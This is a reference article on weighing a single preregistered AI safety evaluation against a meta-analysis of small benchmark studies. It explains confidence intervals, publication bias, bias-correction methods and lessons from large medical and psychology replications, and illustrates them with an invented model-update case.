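# Weighing a single preregistered AI safety evaluation against a meta-analysis of small benchmark studies

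## Two ways to estimate a safety property, and how each goes wrong

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system behaves safely or dangerously under set conditions, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses or the share of medical questions that it answers without a dangerous error. Evidence about such a property comes in two main forms. One team can run a large evaluation and preregister it, which means publishing a dated record of its hypotheses, design and analysis before anyone has seen the data. Or many teams can run small benchmark studies, in which a model answers a fixed set of test items, and an analyst can combine their results into one estimate through a meta-analysis. Medicine and psychology have long produced both kinds of evidence on the same questions, and large trials in those fields have sometimes contradicted earlier pooled results.

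In an invented case, a developer updates a chat model and wants to know whether its answers have become less safe. (The figures here and below are this reference's own arithmetic.) One preregistered evaluation gives 4,000 prompts to the old version and 4,000 comparable prompts to the new one. The share of safe answers falls from 90% to 88%, a drop of 2 percentage points (pp), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.4 pp. A meta-analysis of twenty published studies, each with 100 prompts per version, gives an estimated drop of 10.6 pp, with an interval from 8.7 to 12.5 pp. The developer might accept the smaller drop but withdraw the update over the larger one. Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, so either the studies measured different things or something distorted at least one of the estimates.

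### What one evaluation estimates

Whether the two figures conflict depends on each study's estimand, the exact quantity it tries to estimate, including the model, prompts, users and setting it covers. Even an accuracy score can leave the estimand unclear. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator has only a sample of that wider set, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For safety, performance on the wider set usually matters more, because users do not limit themselves to an evaluator's prompts.

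*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions, so ordinary sampling theory applies. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. For a share p of safe answers among n independent prompts, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3 pp for a 90% rate on 100 prompts and just under 0.5 pp on 4,000. For a difference between two separately tested versions, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 4.4 pp for each small study in the invented case and 0.7 pp for the large evaluation. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. By convention, a difference is statistically significant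 at the 5% level when this interval excludes zero.

The formula assumes independent prompts, but benchmark items often come in families, such as several questions about one passage or one problem in many languages. Miller found that a standard error that allows for these families was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and almost twice the naive one on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Noise also comes from models that sample their answers at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, the score of such a model can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. A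 large evaluation with a carelessly computed interval can therefore look much more precise than it is.

If both versions answer the same prompts, evaluators can gain some precision with little extra work by analysing the difference in scores prompt by prompt. This removes the variation caused by prompt difficulty that both versions share. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

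Power is the probability that a study returns a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Miller calculates that, with pairing and a 5% false-positive rate, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Without pairing, an evaluation needs about 3,800 prompts per arm (condition compared) to detect a drop of 2 pp from a 90% baseline. The large evaluation in the invented case just meets this requirement. A study with 100 prompts per arm has about 7% power to detect the same drop, so it is underpowered, meaning too small to have a good chance of detecting the true effect.

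A non-significant result from an underpowered study is not evidence of safety. To support the claim that an update has changed little, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The usual procedure is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 5 pp, the large evaluation passes because its 90% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 pp, even though its drop is also statistically significant. A study with 100 prompts per arm that observed zero difference would fail, because its interval would extend about 7 pp either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with a check on the method itself, which compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

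### How a meta-analysis combines studies

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the health-evidence network Cochrane, describes a two-stage procedure. The analyst first expresses every study's result in the same terms, here as a drop in percentage points with its standard error, and then takes a weighted average. The usual weight is the inverse of the variance (one divided by the square of the standard error), which makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. With these weights, the 4,000-prompt evaluation would count for about 40 times as much as a single 100-prompt study.

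A fixed-effect meta-analysis calculates its confidence interval on the assumption that every study estimates the same effect, so results differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effects to vary, usually along a normal distribution, and estimates their average. The standard deviation of the true effects is called the between-study spread, or tau. Benchmark studies differ in their configuration, meaning the combination of model version, prompt format, surrounding software and settings, so their true effects are unlikely to be identical. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports that, of 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model, 26 had potentially moderate or large differences in effect between studies, and the reviewers had not justified their choice of model. Ignoring such differences makes the pooled confidence interval too narrow.

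Under random effects, each study's weight is one divided by the sum of its squared standard error and tau squared. Because tau squared is the same for every study, adding it brings the weights closer together and gives small studies more weight relative to large ones. In a worked table from Cochrane covering five trials of inpatient rehabilitation, moving to random effects lowers the most precise trial's share of the total weight from 39% to 34% and raises the least precise trial's share from 9% to 11%. This makes sense if every study has its own true effect, because even a perfectly measured study then provides only one draw from the distribution of effects, and several rough studies can reveal more about the average than one precise study does.

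Publication bias arises when studies with striking or significant results are more likely to be published, and it tends to inflate the results of small studies most. Deeks and colleagues warn that a random-effects analysis worsens this bias. A fixed-effect analysis suffers less, but it is also strictly inappropriate when there is real variation between studies. They add that a random-effects average is correct only if the studies' biases fall evenly on both sides of the truth, which they consider unlikely.

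I-squared estimates the percentage of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. It equals tau squared divided by the sum of tau squared and the typical squared standard error, so it depends on how large the studies are. A tau of 3 pp gives an I-squared of about 32% among studies with 100 prompts per arm and about 95% among studies with 4,000, although the true effects vary equally in both groups.

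A prediction interval is in percentage points and gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting is expected to lie. Its formula is M ± t × √(tau² + SE²), where M is the pooled average, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies (about 2.1 for twenty). A developer about to deploy the updated model somewhere new needs this interval because the confidence interval only locates the average, and with many studies it can be very narrow even when the true effects differ widely. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and the effect shows no clear relation to study size.

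Pooling has strengths that no single study can match. When studies differ in their settings, an analyst can examine how consistent an effect is across them. Pooled studies may also be the only source with adequate statistical power for rare outcomes, which include many of the worst failures of AI systems. Deeks and colleagues still advise care with the method for these outcomes, because many standard formulas become unsuitable when events are few.

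### Selection by significance: a worked example

Selective publication can produce the 10.6 pp drop that the twenty small studies show in the invented case. The calculation is again the reference's own arithmetic. Suppose the true rate of safe answers is 90% before the update and 88% after it, and chance is the only source of error in the studies. Each study has a standard error of about 4.4 pp, so an observed drop is significant only if it exceeds about 8.7 pp, more than four times the true drop. Chance must add at least 6.7 pp for a study to reach that threshold. This happens in roughly 7% of studies, and the drops in those studies average about 10.6 pp. If only those studies are published, twenty published studies imply that about 300 were run.

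| | Twenty unselected studies | Twenty studies selected for a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Studies run | 20 | about 300 |
| Average observed drop | 2.0 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Standard error of the pooled estimate | 1.0 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1 to 3.9 pp | 8.7 to 12.5 pp |

Twenty unselected studies with a combined 2,000 prompts per arm give a pooled estimate as precise as that of one evaluation with 2,000 prompts per arm, so small study size alone does no harm. The harm comes from selecting studies by significance, which filters small studies most severely. The standard error doesn't reveal this selection because its formula ignores how studies entered the pool. I-squared doesn't reveal it either. The selected results cluster just above the significance threshold, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 pp compared with the 4.4 pp expected from chance alone, so tau and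 I-squared are both zero and the twenty significant studies appear to agree closely.

Statisticians call this mechanism the significance filter or the winner's curse. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes it to selective attention to significant results, not to sampling or significance tests themselves. Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two errors that follow from it. A Type M (magnitude) error is the factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect, and a Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes their simulation of a study with 6% power, in which significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect and 24% had the wrong sign. The errors are milder in the invented case, where significant results overstate the drop about fivefold and about 11% of them point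 to an improvement.

The studies' own confidence intervals offer little protection. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) finds that when power is below 50%, the intervals of studies that pass the filter contain the true value too rarely. In the invented case, the selected studies' "95%" intervals contain the true drop only about 62% of the time. A stricter threshold can worsen the exaggeration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which guards against false alarms. But if journals used that level to filter studies of 100 prompts per arm, fewer than 1% would pass, and those would show an average drop of about 14 pp. The stricter level helps only if sample sizes are adequate and the results that miss it are also published.

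It is an extreme assumption that none of the remaining studies are published. If one in five of them also reached print, the published average would fall to about 3.8 pp, and if one in twenty did, to about 6.8 pp. But much the same record could arise without 300 separate studies, if twenty teams each tried some fifteen prompt sets or model settings and wrote up a comparison that came out significant. This is selective reporting, which means choosing which outcomes, models, prompts or analyses to report after seeing the results. Conditions in AI research favour both kinds of selection. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, observe that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and that many papers use varying numbers of samples or omit the number. Their observations make some distortion likely but don't establish how large it is.

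Adding the large evaluation to the pool does not fully correct the pooled estimate. Under a fixed-effect model, the large evaluation carries two-thirds of the weight and brings the pooled drop down to 4.9 pp. A random-effects model, using the common DerSimonian and Laird method to estimate tau, treats the disagreement between the large evaluation and the small studies as real variation and puts tau at about 4.4 pp. The large evaluation's weight then falls to 9% and the pooled drop returns to 9.8 pp, with a prediction interval from 0.2 to 19.5 pp. That interval contains the true drop of 2 pp but is too wide to settle whether the developer should withdraw the update.

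### What a single evaluation leaves open

A large evaluation avoids the significance filter if its team publishes whatever it finds. But its narrow confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, and adding prompts does not reduce other errors. If all 4,000 prompts reflect one team's idea of a dangerous request, the result holds for requests of that kind. Even the wider estimand that NIST calls generalized accuracy extends only to questions similar to those tested.

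Scoring errors can also distort the estimate. Suppose an automated grader mislabels one answer in ten, safe and unsafe alike. A true drop of 2 pp then appears as 1.6 pp on average, whether the evaluator uses 100 prompts or 100,000. If the grader instead scores polite answers as safer, and the update makes the model's answers more polite, the evaluation may show an improvement when safety has declined.

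The result is also tied to a particular time, because developers replace and modify models quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI effects in general. Its template for a well-scoped claim specifies the population and task, the kind of AI access, the comparison condition, the outcome and the study period, and requires additional evidence for anything beyond that scope. The guidelines concern trials with human participants, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a benchmark run on one model version.

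The result of a single evaluation also depends on one team's judgement. The same guidelines cite a large project by Aczel and colleagues in the social and behavioural sciences, in which other researchers reanalysed existing data with alternative defensible methods. They reached the same qualitative conclusion in 74% of cases, but only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original numerical estimate. The guidelines give no comparable figure for AI evaluations, so this is a caution by analogy. The error formula that compares the two kinds of estimate also depends on tau, which a single evaluation in one configuration can't estimate. A varied pool of studies can, though the estimate may be distorted.

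### What preregistration prevents and what it cannot

Researchers preregister a study by recording their decisions before they see the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how they usually enter their hypotheses, sampling plan, exclusions, outcome measures and statistical models on a platform such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which issues a time-stamped document. Readers can then see which analyses the team planned and which it added later. They may also learn of null results that would otherwise have gone unreported.

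Without such a record, an evaluator has wide freedom to choose what to report. Someone who tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, when no true effect exists, has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Choices about the question itself can matter even more. Hofman and colleagues describe their lead author's earlier work on predicting how often users will repost a social-media message. Accuracy came close to 100% when the task was to classify whether a message would reach ten reposts, which is easy because few messages do. On the same data, the model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. A team that chose its task after seeing both results could report only the near-perfect accuracy.

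Hofman and colleagues propose registering machine learning studies in two steps. Before training any model, researchers record the question, data, metrics and baselines for comparison. Before opening the test set, the data held back for a final check, they record the finished model and any changes of plan. Six doctoral students tried the protocol in 90-minute sessions. When interviewers then asked what they would do if the test accuracy disappointed them, half described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would compromise the final estimate unless they reported it fully. The students had just completed a form meant to discourage this, but six people at one university are too few to show how common it is.

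Preregistration does not ensure that the plan is good. Hofman and colleagues point out that a team can faithfully follow a registered plan whose metric is a poor proxy for success in deployment, or whose data set does not represent the cases of interest. A registered result can also fail to carry over when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. In the invented case, registration would not fix the flawed grader or the narrow set of prompts.

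Preregistration also depends on authors reporting every registered analysis and every deviation, and on reviewers comparing the paper with the plan. One of the students remarked that a motivated researcher could depart from a plan without anyone noticing. A team may also register a study and never publish it, so published results can still be selected for significance. Registered reports address this problem because reviewers accept a study based on its plan, before the researchers run it. AI conferences have experimented with the format, notably in workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that, as of 2025, AI research venues did not require preregistration.

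Analysts who pool studies can also register a protocol that fixes in advance which studies they will include and which subgroups they will compare. Deeks and colleagues recommend this, but caution that true pre-specification is difficult in a review because the reviewers often know some of the relevant results when they draft the protocol. A protocol limits the analysts' choices, but the 280 unpublished studies will still be missing from the analysis.

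## Large trials against earlier pooled results in medicine and psychology

In medicine, researchers can check a meta-analysis of small trials against a later trial large enough to measure the same effect with little sampling error. Psychology has a newer version of this test, in which many laboratories follow one preregistered protocol to study an effect that already has a meta-analysis.

### Magnesium after a heart attack

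In 1991 Teo, Yusuf and colleagues pooled seven small randomised trials of intravenous magnesium for patients with a suspected heart attack. Together the trials included 1,301 patients, of whom 78 died. Magnesium appeared to cut the odds of death by 55% (95% confidence interval about one third to two thirds). A year later LIMIT-2, a trial of 2,316 patients in Leicester, found a smaller but still significant 24% reduction in deaths. Magnesium was cheap and easy to give, so the case for using it widely looked good.

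ISIS-4, the Fourth International Study of Infarct Survival, then enrolled 58,050 patients and reported its results in 1995. Slightly more patients died with magnesium than without it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

| | Patients | Deaths with magnesium | Deaths without magnesium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small trials (pooled 1991) | 1,301 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| LIMIT-2 (1992) | 2,316 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
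| ISIS-4 (1995) | 58,050 | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| MAGIC (2002) | 6,213 | 15.3% | 15.2% |

Defenders of magnesium blamed the timing, arguing that the drug protects heart muscle only if it is already in the blood when the blocked artery reopens. Doctors in LIMIT-2 gave it before any clot-dissolving drug, whereas patients entered ISIS-4 a median of about eight hours after their symptoms began and usually received the clot-dissolving drug first. The ISIS-4 investigators replied that they saw no benefit in any subgroup, including patients treated early and those who received no clot-dissolving drug. This was reasonable but not decisive, because nobody had randomised the timing, and patients who reach hospital early differ from those who arrive late.

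The MAGIC trial (Magnesium in Coronaries) tested the timing argument by giving magnesium early to high-risk patients enrolled within six hours of their first symptoms. Death rates after 30 days were almost identical in the two groups. Magnesium might still benefit some other kind of patient, but if the timing explanation were right, early treatment should have reduced deaths in this trial, and it did not. It is more likely that the early estimate rested on a few dozen deaths in trials that were published partly because their results looked good.

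As in the invented example in the previous section, a random-effects model sharply reduces the weight of a very large study that joins a biased pool. If the seven small trials are treated as one result and combined with LIMIT-2 and ISIS-4, a fixed-effect analysis gives ISIS-4 94% of the weight, and the pooled odds ratio is 1.03. (The odds ratio is the odds of death with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.) A random-effects analysis by the DerSimonian and Laird method gives ISIS-4 only 39% of the weight, although it enrolled 94% of the patients, and the pooled odds ratio falls to 0.74. The interval, 0.48 to 1.16, no longer excludes zero benefit, but the point estimate still suggests that magnesium saves about a quarter of the patients who would otherwise die.

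### How often large trials contradict the pool

The magnesium case became famous because the contradiction was so stark, so it is a poor guide to how often large trials contradict earlier meta-analyses. To estimate the rate, LeLorier and colleagues in 1997 compared 12 large trials, each with at least 1,000 patients, with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same questions, across 40 outcomes. The large trials agreed with the meta-analyses 68% of the time when the meta-analyses had found a significant benefit and 67% of the time when they had found no significant benefit. Many readers took this to mean that meta-analyses mislead about one time in three.

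That reading depends on how one defines disagreement. LeLorier and colleagues counted a conflict whenever one source reached statistical significance and the other did not. Under that definition, odds ratios of 0.80 (interval 0.66 to 0.97) and 0.84 (interval 0.69 to 1.02) would conflict, although they are nearly the same. They found that the two estimates differed by more than chance allows in only 5 of the 40 pairs. But this comparison can miss a small difference when either estimate is imprecise, so 5 in 40 is not a reliable estimate of the error rate either.

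Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, raised the threshold for a large trial to 10,000 participants and compared effect sizes rather than statistical significance. They found 82 such trials in published meta-analyses, most of them on heart disease. For each question, they divided the odds ratio from the large trials by the odds ratio from the smaller ones. A result above 1 means that the treatment looked better in the smaller trials.

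Across 35 comparisons on the trials' main outcomes, this ratio averaged 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Only two comparisons differed by more than chance would explain. The smaller trials had more favourable results for the heart drug ivabradine, while the very large trials had more favourable results for a group of newer anti-clotting drugs. For deaths from any cause, the average across 26 comparisons was also 1.00.

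The agreement weakened when Kastrati and colleagues kept only the small trials that had appeared by the time of the first very large one. These are the trials available to someone deciding whether to trust a pooled result. The ratio rose to 1.05 (interval 1.01 to 1.10), so an odds ratio of 0.85 in the early trials would correspond to about 0.89 in the large one. Early small trials also had more favourable results than later small trials, by a ratio of 1.10. The large trial may have influenced which results were published later, since investigators who know the result from 15,000 patients are less likely to publish a startling result from 300. A meta-analysis that includes those later trials will therefore make the earlier evidence seem closer to the large trial's result than it was.

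A bias of 5% in the odds ratio is modest, but it comes from a comparison in which even the "smaller" trials were large, with a median of 1,639 participants and several with more than 9,000. *Small studies may overestimate the effect sizes in critical care meta-analyses* (Zhang, Xu and Ni, 2013) divided 317 intensive-care trials from 27 meta-analyses into small and large at 100 patients per arm and compared their effects on mortality. The odds ratios in the small trials were on average 0.60 times those in the large ones. If the large trials showed no effect, the small ones would appear to cut the odds of death by 40%.

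Zhang and colleagues report an interval of 0.53 to 0.68, which is probably too narrow because they combined the 27 ratios with a fixed-effect model even though the ratios varied by more than chance. Only five of the 27 were individually significant. The small trials also had weaker methods. Of those with fewer than 100 patients per arm, 51% adequately concealed which treatment the next patient would receive, compared with 82% of the large trials. Small size, weak methods and selective publication therefore occur together here, and Zhang and colleagues could not separate their effects. Their measures of trial quality did not explain the differences between meta-analyses. They also mention that small trials may deliver the treatment more carefully, in which case part of the larger effect would be real.

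### Fifteen effects in psychology

In medicine the small trials were randomised and often registered. Much of the older psychological literature had small samples and no public plan, so selection could bias its results more. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, searched for psychological effects with both a published meta-analysis and a preregistered multi-laboratory replication, and found 15. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of these effects. Across all 15, the meta-analytic estimate was on average almost three times as large as the replication estimate. An earlier preprint, *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (2019), reported similar results from 17 pairs, covering more than 1,200 effect sizes and 370,000 participants.

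The unit here is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Stanley, Doucouliagos and Havranek (2025), in *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations*, report that ordinary random-effects estimates exceeded the replication estimates by an average of 0.26. Together with the threefold ratio, that implies pooled estimates of about 0.39 and replication estimates of about 0.13. They also report that the random-effects analyses had a false-positive rate of 100% when judged against the replications, meaning that the meta-analysis found a significant effect in every case where the replication found none.

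Kvarven and colleagues point out that a multi-laboratory replication is itself a meta-analysis, because its organisers pool one estimate from each laboratory. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pooling fails. The two pools differ in how results enter them. Laboratories in a replication project contribute their results whatever they turn out to be, whereas authors and editors choose which results reach the published literature.

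### Three ways to correct a biased pool

Kvarven and colleagues also tested three methods an analyst could have used to correct the meta-analyses without running a replication. Each method infers the missing studies from a different pattern in the published ones. The invented case, with a true drop of 2 pp and a published average of 10.6 pp, can illustrate how they work.

Trim-and-fill starts from a funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its precision. Precise studies should cluster near the average while imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results stay unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel is empty. The method trims the most extreme studies from the fuller side until the plot is symmetrical, then takes the centre of the remaining studies as its estimate. It then restores the trimmed studies and adds a mirror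 image of each on the empty side, so that the confidence interval reflects the full scatter.

In the invented case, every published study shows a drop above 8.7 pp, and the centre of a set of studies can't lie below the smallest of them. Trim-and-fill will therefore return a figure above 8.7 pp however severe the selection was. In simulations published on Data Colada, a blog on research methods, the method generally failed to remove publication bias that existed and could also "correct" for bias that didn't.

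PET-PEESE (precision-effect test and precision-effect estimate with standard error) uses the link between a study's size and its result to adjust for selection by significance, which inflates small studies most. The analyst fits a line through the effects against their standard errors, giving precise studies more weight. The line's value at a standard error of zero estimates the result of an infinitely large study. PET fits a straight line in the standard error. PEESE uses the squared standard error because, when a real effect exists, selection barely affects the largest studies and the bias shrinks quickly as studies grow. Analysts usually run PET first and switch to PEESE if PET finds a significant effect.

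Suppose the true drop is again 2 pp, but teams ran studies of 100, 400 and 1,600 prompts per arm and published only significant drops. The average published drops would be about 10.6, 5.5 and 3.0 pp, respectively. With equal numbers of published studies of each size, an ordinary fixed-effect average gives 3.8 pp, PET gives 0.5 pp and PEESE gives 2.6 pp. PEESE comes closest and PET corrects too much, but the choice between them depends on a significance test that could favor either. Neither method works in the original invented case, where all twenty studies had 100 prompts per arm, because both fit a line across studies that differ in precision.

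Selection models represent the publication filter explicitly. The three-parameter version that Kvarven and colleagues used estimates the average effect, the between-study spread, and how likely a non-significant result is to be published relative to a significant one. The analyst finds the values that make the published results most probable. If the analyst estimates that significant results were five times as likely to be published, each published non-significant study in effect counts as five.

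When no non-significant study survives, the model can estimate the effect only from how the published results bunch above the threshold. For the twenty studies in the invented case, an analyst who knew the exact filter, and knew that the true effect didn't vary, would recover about 2 pp on average. But the standard error would be about 2.5 pp, compared with 1.0 pp in the naive analysis, so the pool is much less precise than it appears.

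### How well the corrections did

Kvarven and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods substantively improved the meta-analytic results. Stanley and colleagues interpreted the same comparison more favourably for one method, PET-PEESE. They reported that it reduced the average excess from 0.26 to 0.051, while the selection model did little better than the uncorrected average. Stanley and one of his two coauthors, Doucouliagos, devised PET-PEESE, which is a reason to seek an independent check.

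The two verdicts can both be right, because a method can be nearly unbiased on average and still miss badly in individual cases. *Estimation Pub bias*, an unfinished online notebook, reruns the simplest form of PEESE on the 15 data sets. In four of them, the corrected estimate was indistinguishable from the replication. In three, the correction moved the estimate the wrong way, because the more precise studies happened to show larger effects and PEESE corrects for that pattern as if it were bias. The added error was slight in two of these, but in the third PEESE pushed the estimate further above the replication than the uncorrected average had been. Someone with a single pooled result and no replication can't tell whether the correction has helped or hurt.

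Selection models do well in simulations but correct too little for publication bias on real data. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* that the simulations share the models' assumption that publication depends only on whether a p-value falls in a certain range. Real authors and editors may also prefer large effects, or prefer a p-value of 0.001 to one of 0.04.

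Bartoš and colleagues' own remedy is to fit many models at once, including several selection models and both PET and PEESE, and to weight each by how well it predicted the data. They illustrate it with nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In an early version of the method, which assumed that journals favour significant results in either direction, models with an effect predicted the data about 98 times better than models without one. After Bartoš and colleagues added models in which journals favour only results in the hoped-for direction, the ratio for the same data fell to 1.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

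*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports that this averaging beats earlier corrections where a trusted benchmark exists. It also reports that specialists in selection methods advise using them to show how the estimate changes under different degrees of bias, rather than to produce a single corrected figure. That seems the sounder use, especially for small pools. The median meta-analysis in Cochrane's database has three effect sizes, according to *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, and no method can infer how studies were selected from only three of them.

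### How much of the gap publication bias can explain

All these scores treat the replication as the truth. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) object in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* that this assumes what needs to be shown. Corrected meta-analyses may still give larger estimates than the replications because the corrections failed, or because the two kinds of study measured different things and there was less bias to correct. Lewis and colleagues accept that a gap exists but consider it largely unexplained.

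The meta-analyses were informative. Across the 15 effects, their estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the replication estimates (interval 0.32 to 0.90). Effects that looked large in the literature tended to be larger in the replications too, so the meta-analyses were better for ranking effects than for measuring their size. That is of some use to a developer who only needs to know which of several risks is the largest, but a threefold error is serious for one who must decide whether a risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

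Their main test assumes the worst about publication bias by discarding every study with a significant result in the expected direction and pooling only the rest. The remaining studies lacked the result that journals prefer, so they can't have been published because of it. The test was feasible for 13 meta-analyses whose estimates exceeded the replication estimates, and it lowered their average estimate from 0.39 to 0.17. In 8 of the 13, the reduced estimate was still above the replication estimate, so no amount of selection of that kind could fully explain the gap in those cases.

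The result is striking, but finding that the gap is "not completely" explained is weaker than finding that it is "largely unexplained". The line that Lewis and colleagues fitted through the 15 pairs predicts a replication estimate of about 0.13 for a meta-analytic estimate of 0.39, an average gap of 0.26. The worst case removes about 0.22 of that gap. The remaining 0.04 or so is small, even if it is present in most of the individual pairs.

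The worst case is also extreme, because it assumes that non-significant results are almost never published. A rough calculation indicates the effect of milder selection. Assume that significant and non-significant studies carry equal weight in a typical pool, so that a pooled estimate of 0.39 combines an average of 0.61 from the significant studies and 0.17 from the others. The corrected estimate would be 0.24 if significant results were five times as likely to be published, and 0.19 if they were twenty times as likely. Fivefold selection would account for a little over half of the average gap, and only very heavy selection would account for most of it.

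The test can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that the published non-significant studies are a fair sample of all non-significant studies. If selective reporting shaped those studies too, their estimates would be too high even though they fell short of significance. A team at Tilburg University examined how much this can matter, using data from preregistered multi-laboratory projects that covered 211 samples and 14 outcome measures. The original analyses followed a fixed plan, so the team could compute what the same laboratories might have reported without one by running many defensible analyses on each sample and selecting by significance. The estimates varied substantially across analyses, and the selection biased the resulting meta-analyses. Every laboratory's study stayed in the pool, so a method designed to detect missing studies would not target this bias. The bias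 could account for some of what Lewis and colleagues leave unexplained, though nobody has measured how much.

### Whether the two sets of studies measured the same effect

Lewis and colleagues prefer to look at differences in what the studies did. One of the 15 effects is that people who imagine a pleasant encounter with a member of another group become more willing to meet such people. The original study asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. Researchers in the meta-analysis studies had chosen groups that suited their own setting. The replication therefore estimates the effect of one fixed script, while the meta-analysis estimates the effect of scripts adapted to local settings.

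Small changes in procedure can greatly change an effect size. Two of the reply's authors had earlier tried to replicate an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect size was 1.49, and their first attempt gave 0.17. Over four more attempts they removed minor differences between their procedure and the original, such as how varied the example pictures were, and the last attempt gave 0.71. This supports the view that procedure can produce gaps of the size in question, but it is only one experiment, and the researchers knew they were hoping for a larger effect.

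Other evidence counts against poor execution as a general explanation. In Many Labs 5, teams retested ten findings whose original authors had doubted an earlier replication's methods. The teams revised the protocols on expert advice, had them peer reviewed before collecting data, and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories. The Center for Open Science, which supports such projects, stated the conclusion in the title of its account, *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well*. Those ten findings are not the 15 effects in dispute, so the result makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

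Variation between studies explains less of the gap than it first seems to. Lewis and colleagues estimate that, in the median meta-analysis, 20% of the true effects were at least as small as the replication's average, so the replication results were unusual but within the range of the literature. If the replications were random draws from that range, though, about half should have landed above its middle. Instead, at least 13 of the 15 fell below the meta-analytic average, which would happen less than once in 250 tries if each direction were equally likely. Random variation between settings would not consistently push the estimates apart in one direction, so something else did.

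In *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size*, Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) examined 68 meta-analyses from 13 preregistered multi-laboratory replication projects. The differences between laboratories were not statistically significant in 48 of the meta-analyses (71%), and the spread was greater where the average effect was larger. By contrast, Stanley and colleagues cite a typical between-study spread of more than 0.3 in psychology's ordinary meta-analyses, more than twice the average replication effect implied by their figures.

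A non-significant test does not prove that the spread was zero, and an effect close to zero has little room to vary. But differences in method could explain the contrast. Laboratories in these projects used the same materials and changed only the participants and the place, and their results varied little. Studies in the published literature also differed in materials, measures and analysis. So a multi-laboratory replication can show that a result holds across universities without showing whether it holds with a different script. For AI systems, the corresponding changes are in prompts, scaffolds (software around the model) and settings, and these can produce a much larger spread.

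## What a pool of published safety benchmarks contains

Analysts could pool the magnesium trials because every trial counted deaths. AI safety benchmarks have no such common outcome, because each benchmark's designers choose its test items and scoring rule. A published score may therefore estimate a quantity that no other study estimates, and correcting for publication bias does not solve that problem.

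As of October 2026, there appears to be no formal meta-analysis of safety benchmark studies, although a recent or obscure one may exist. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe *Safetywashing* as a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, but they correlated the scores of a few dozen models across benchmarks and did not combine published effects.

### Scores that share a name

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. For each metric, it records what the metric counts, who or what judges the answers, and how the judgements combine into a score. Metrics with the same or similar names often measure different things.

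| Type of metric | Meaning in one benchmark | Meaning in another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of short factual questions answered correctly | Share of explicit rules obeyed |
| Safety score | Strict non-disclosure of forbidden information | Weighted score for the safety of medical answers |
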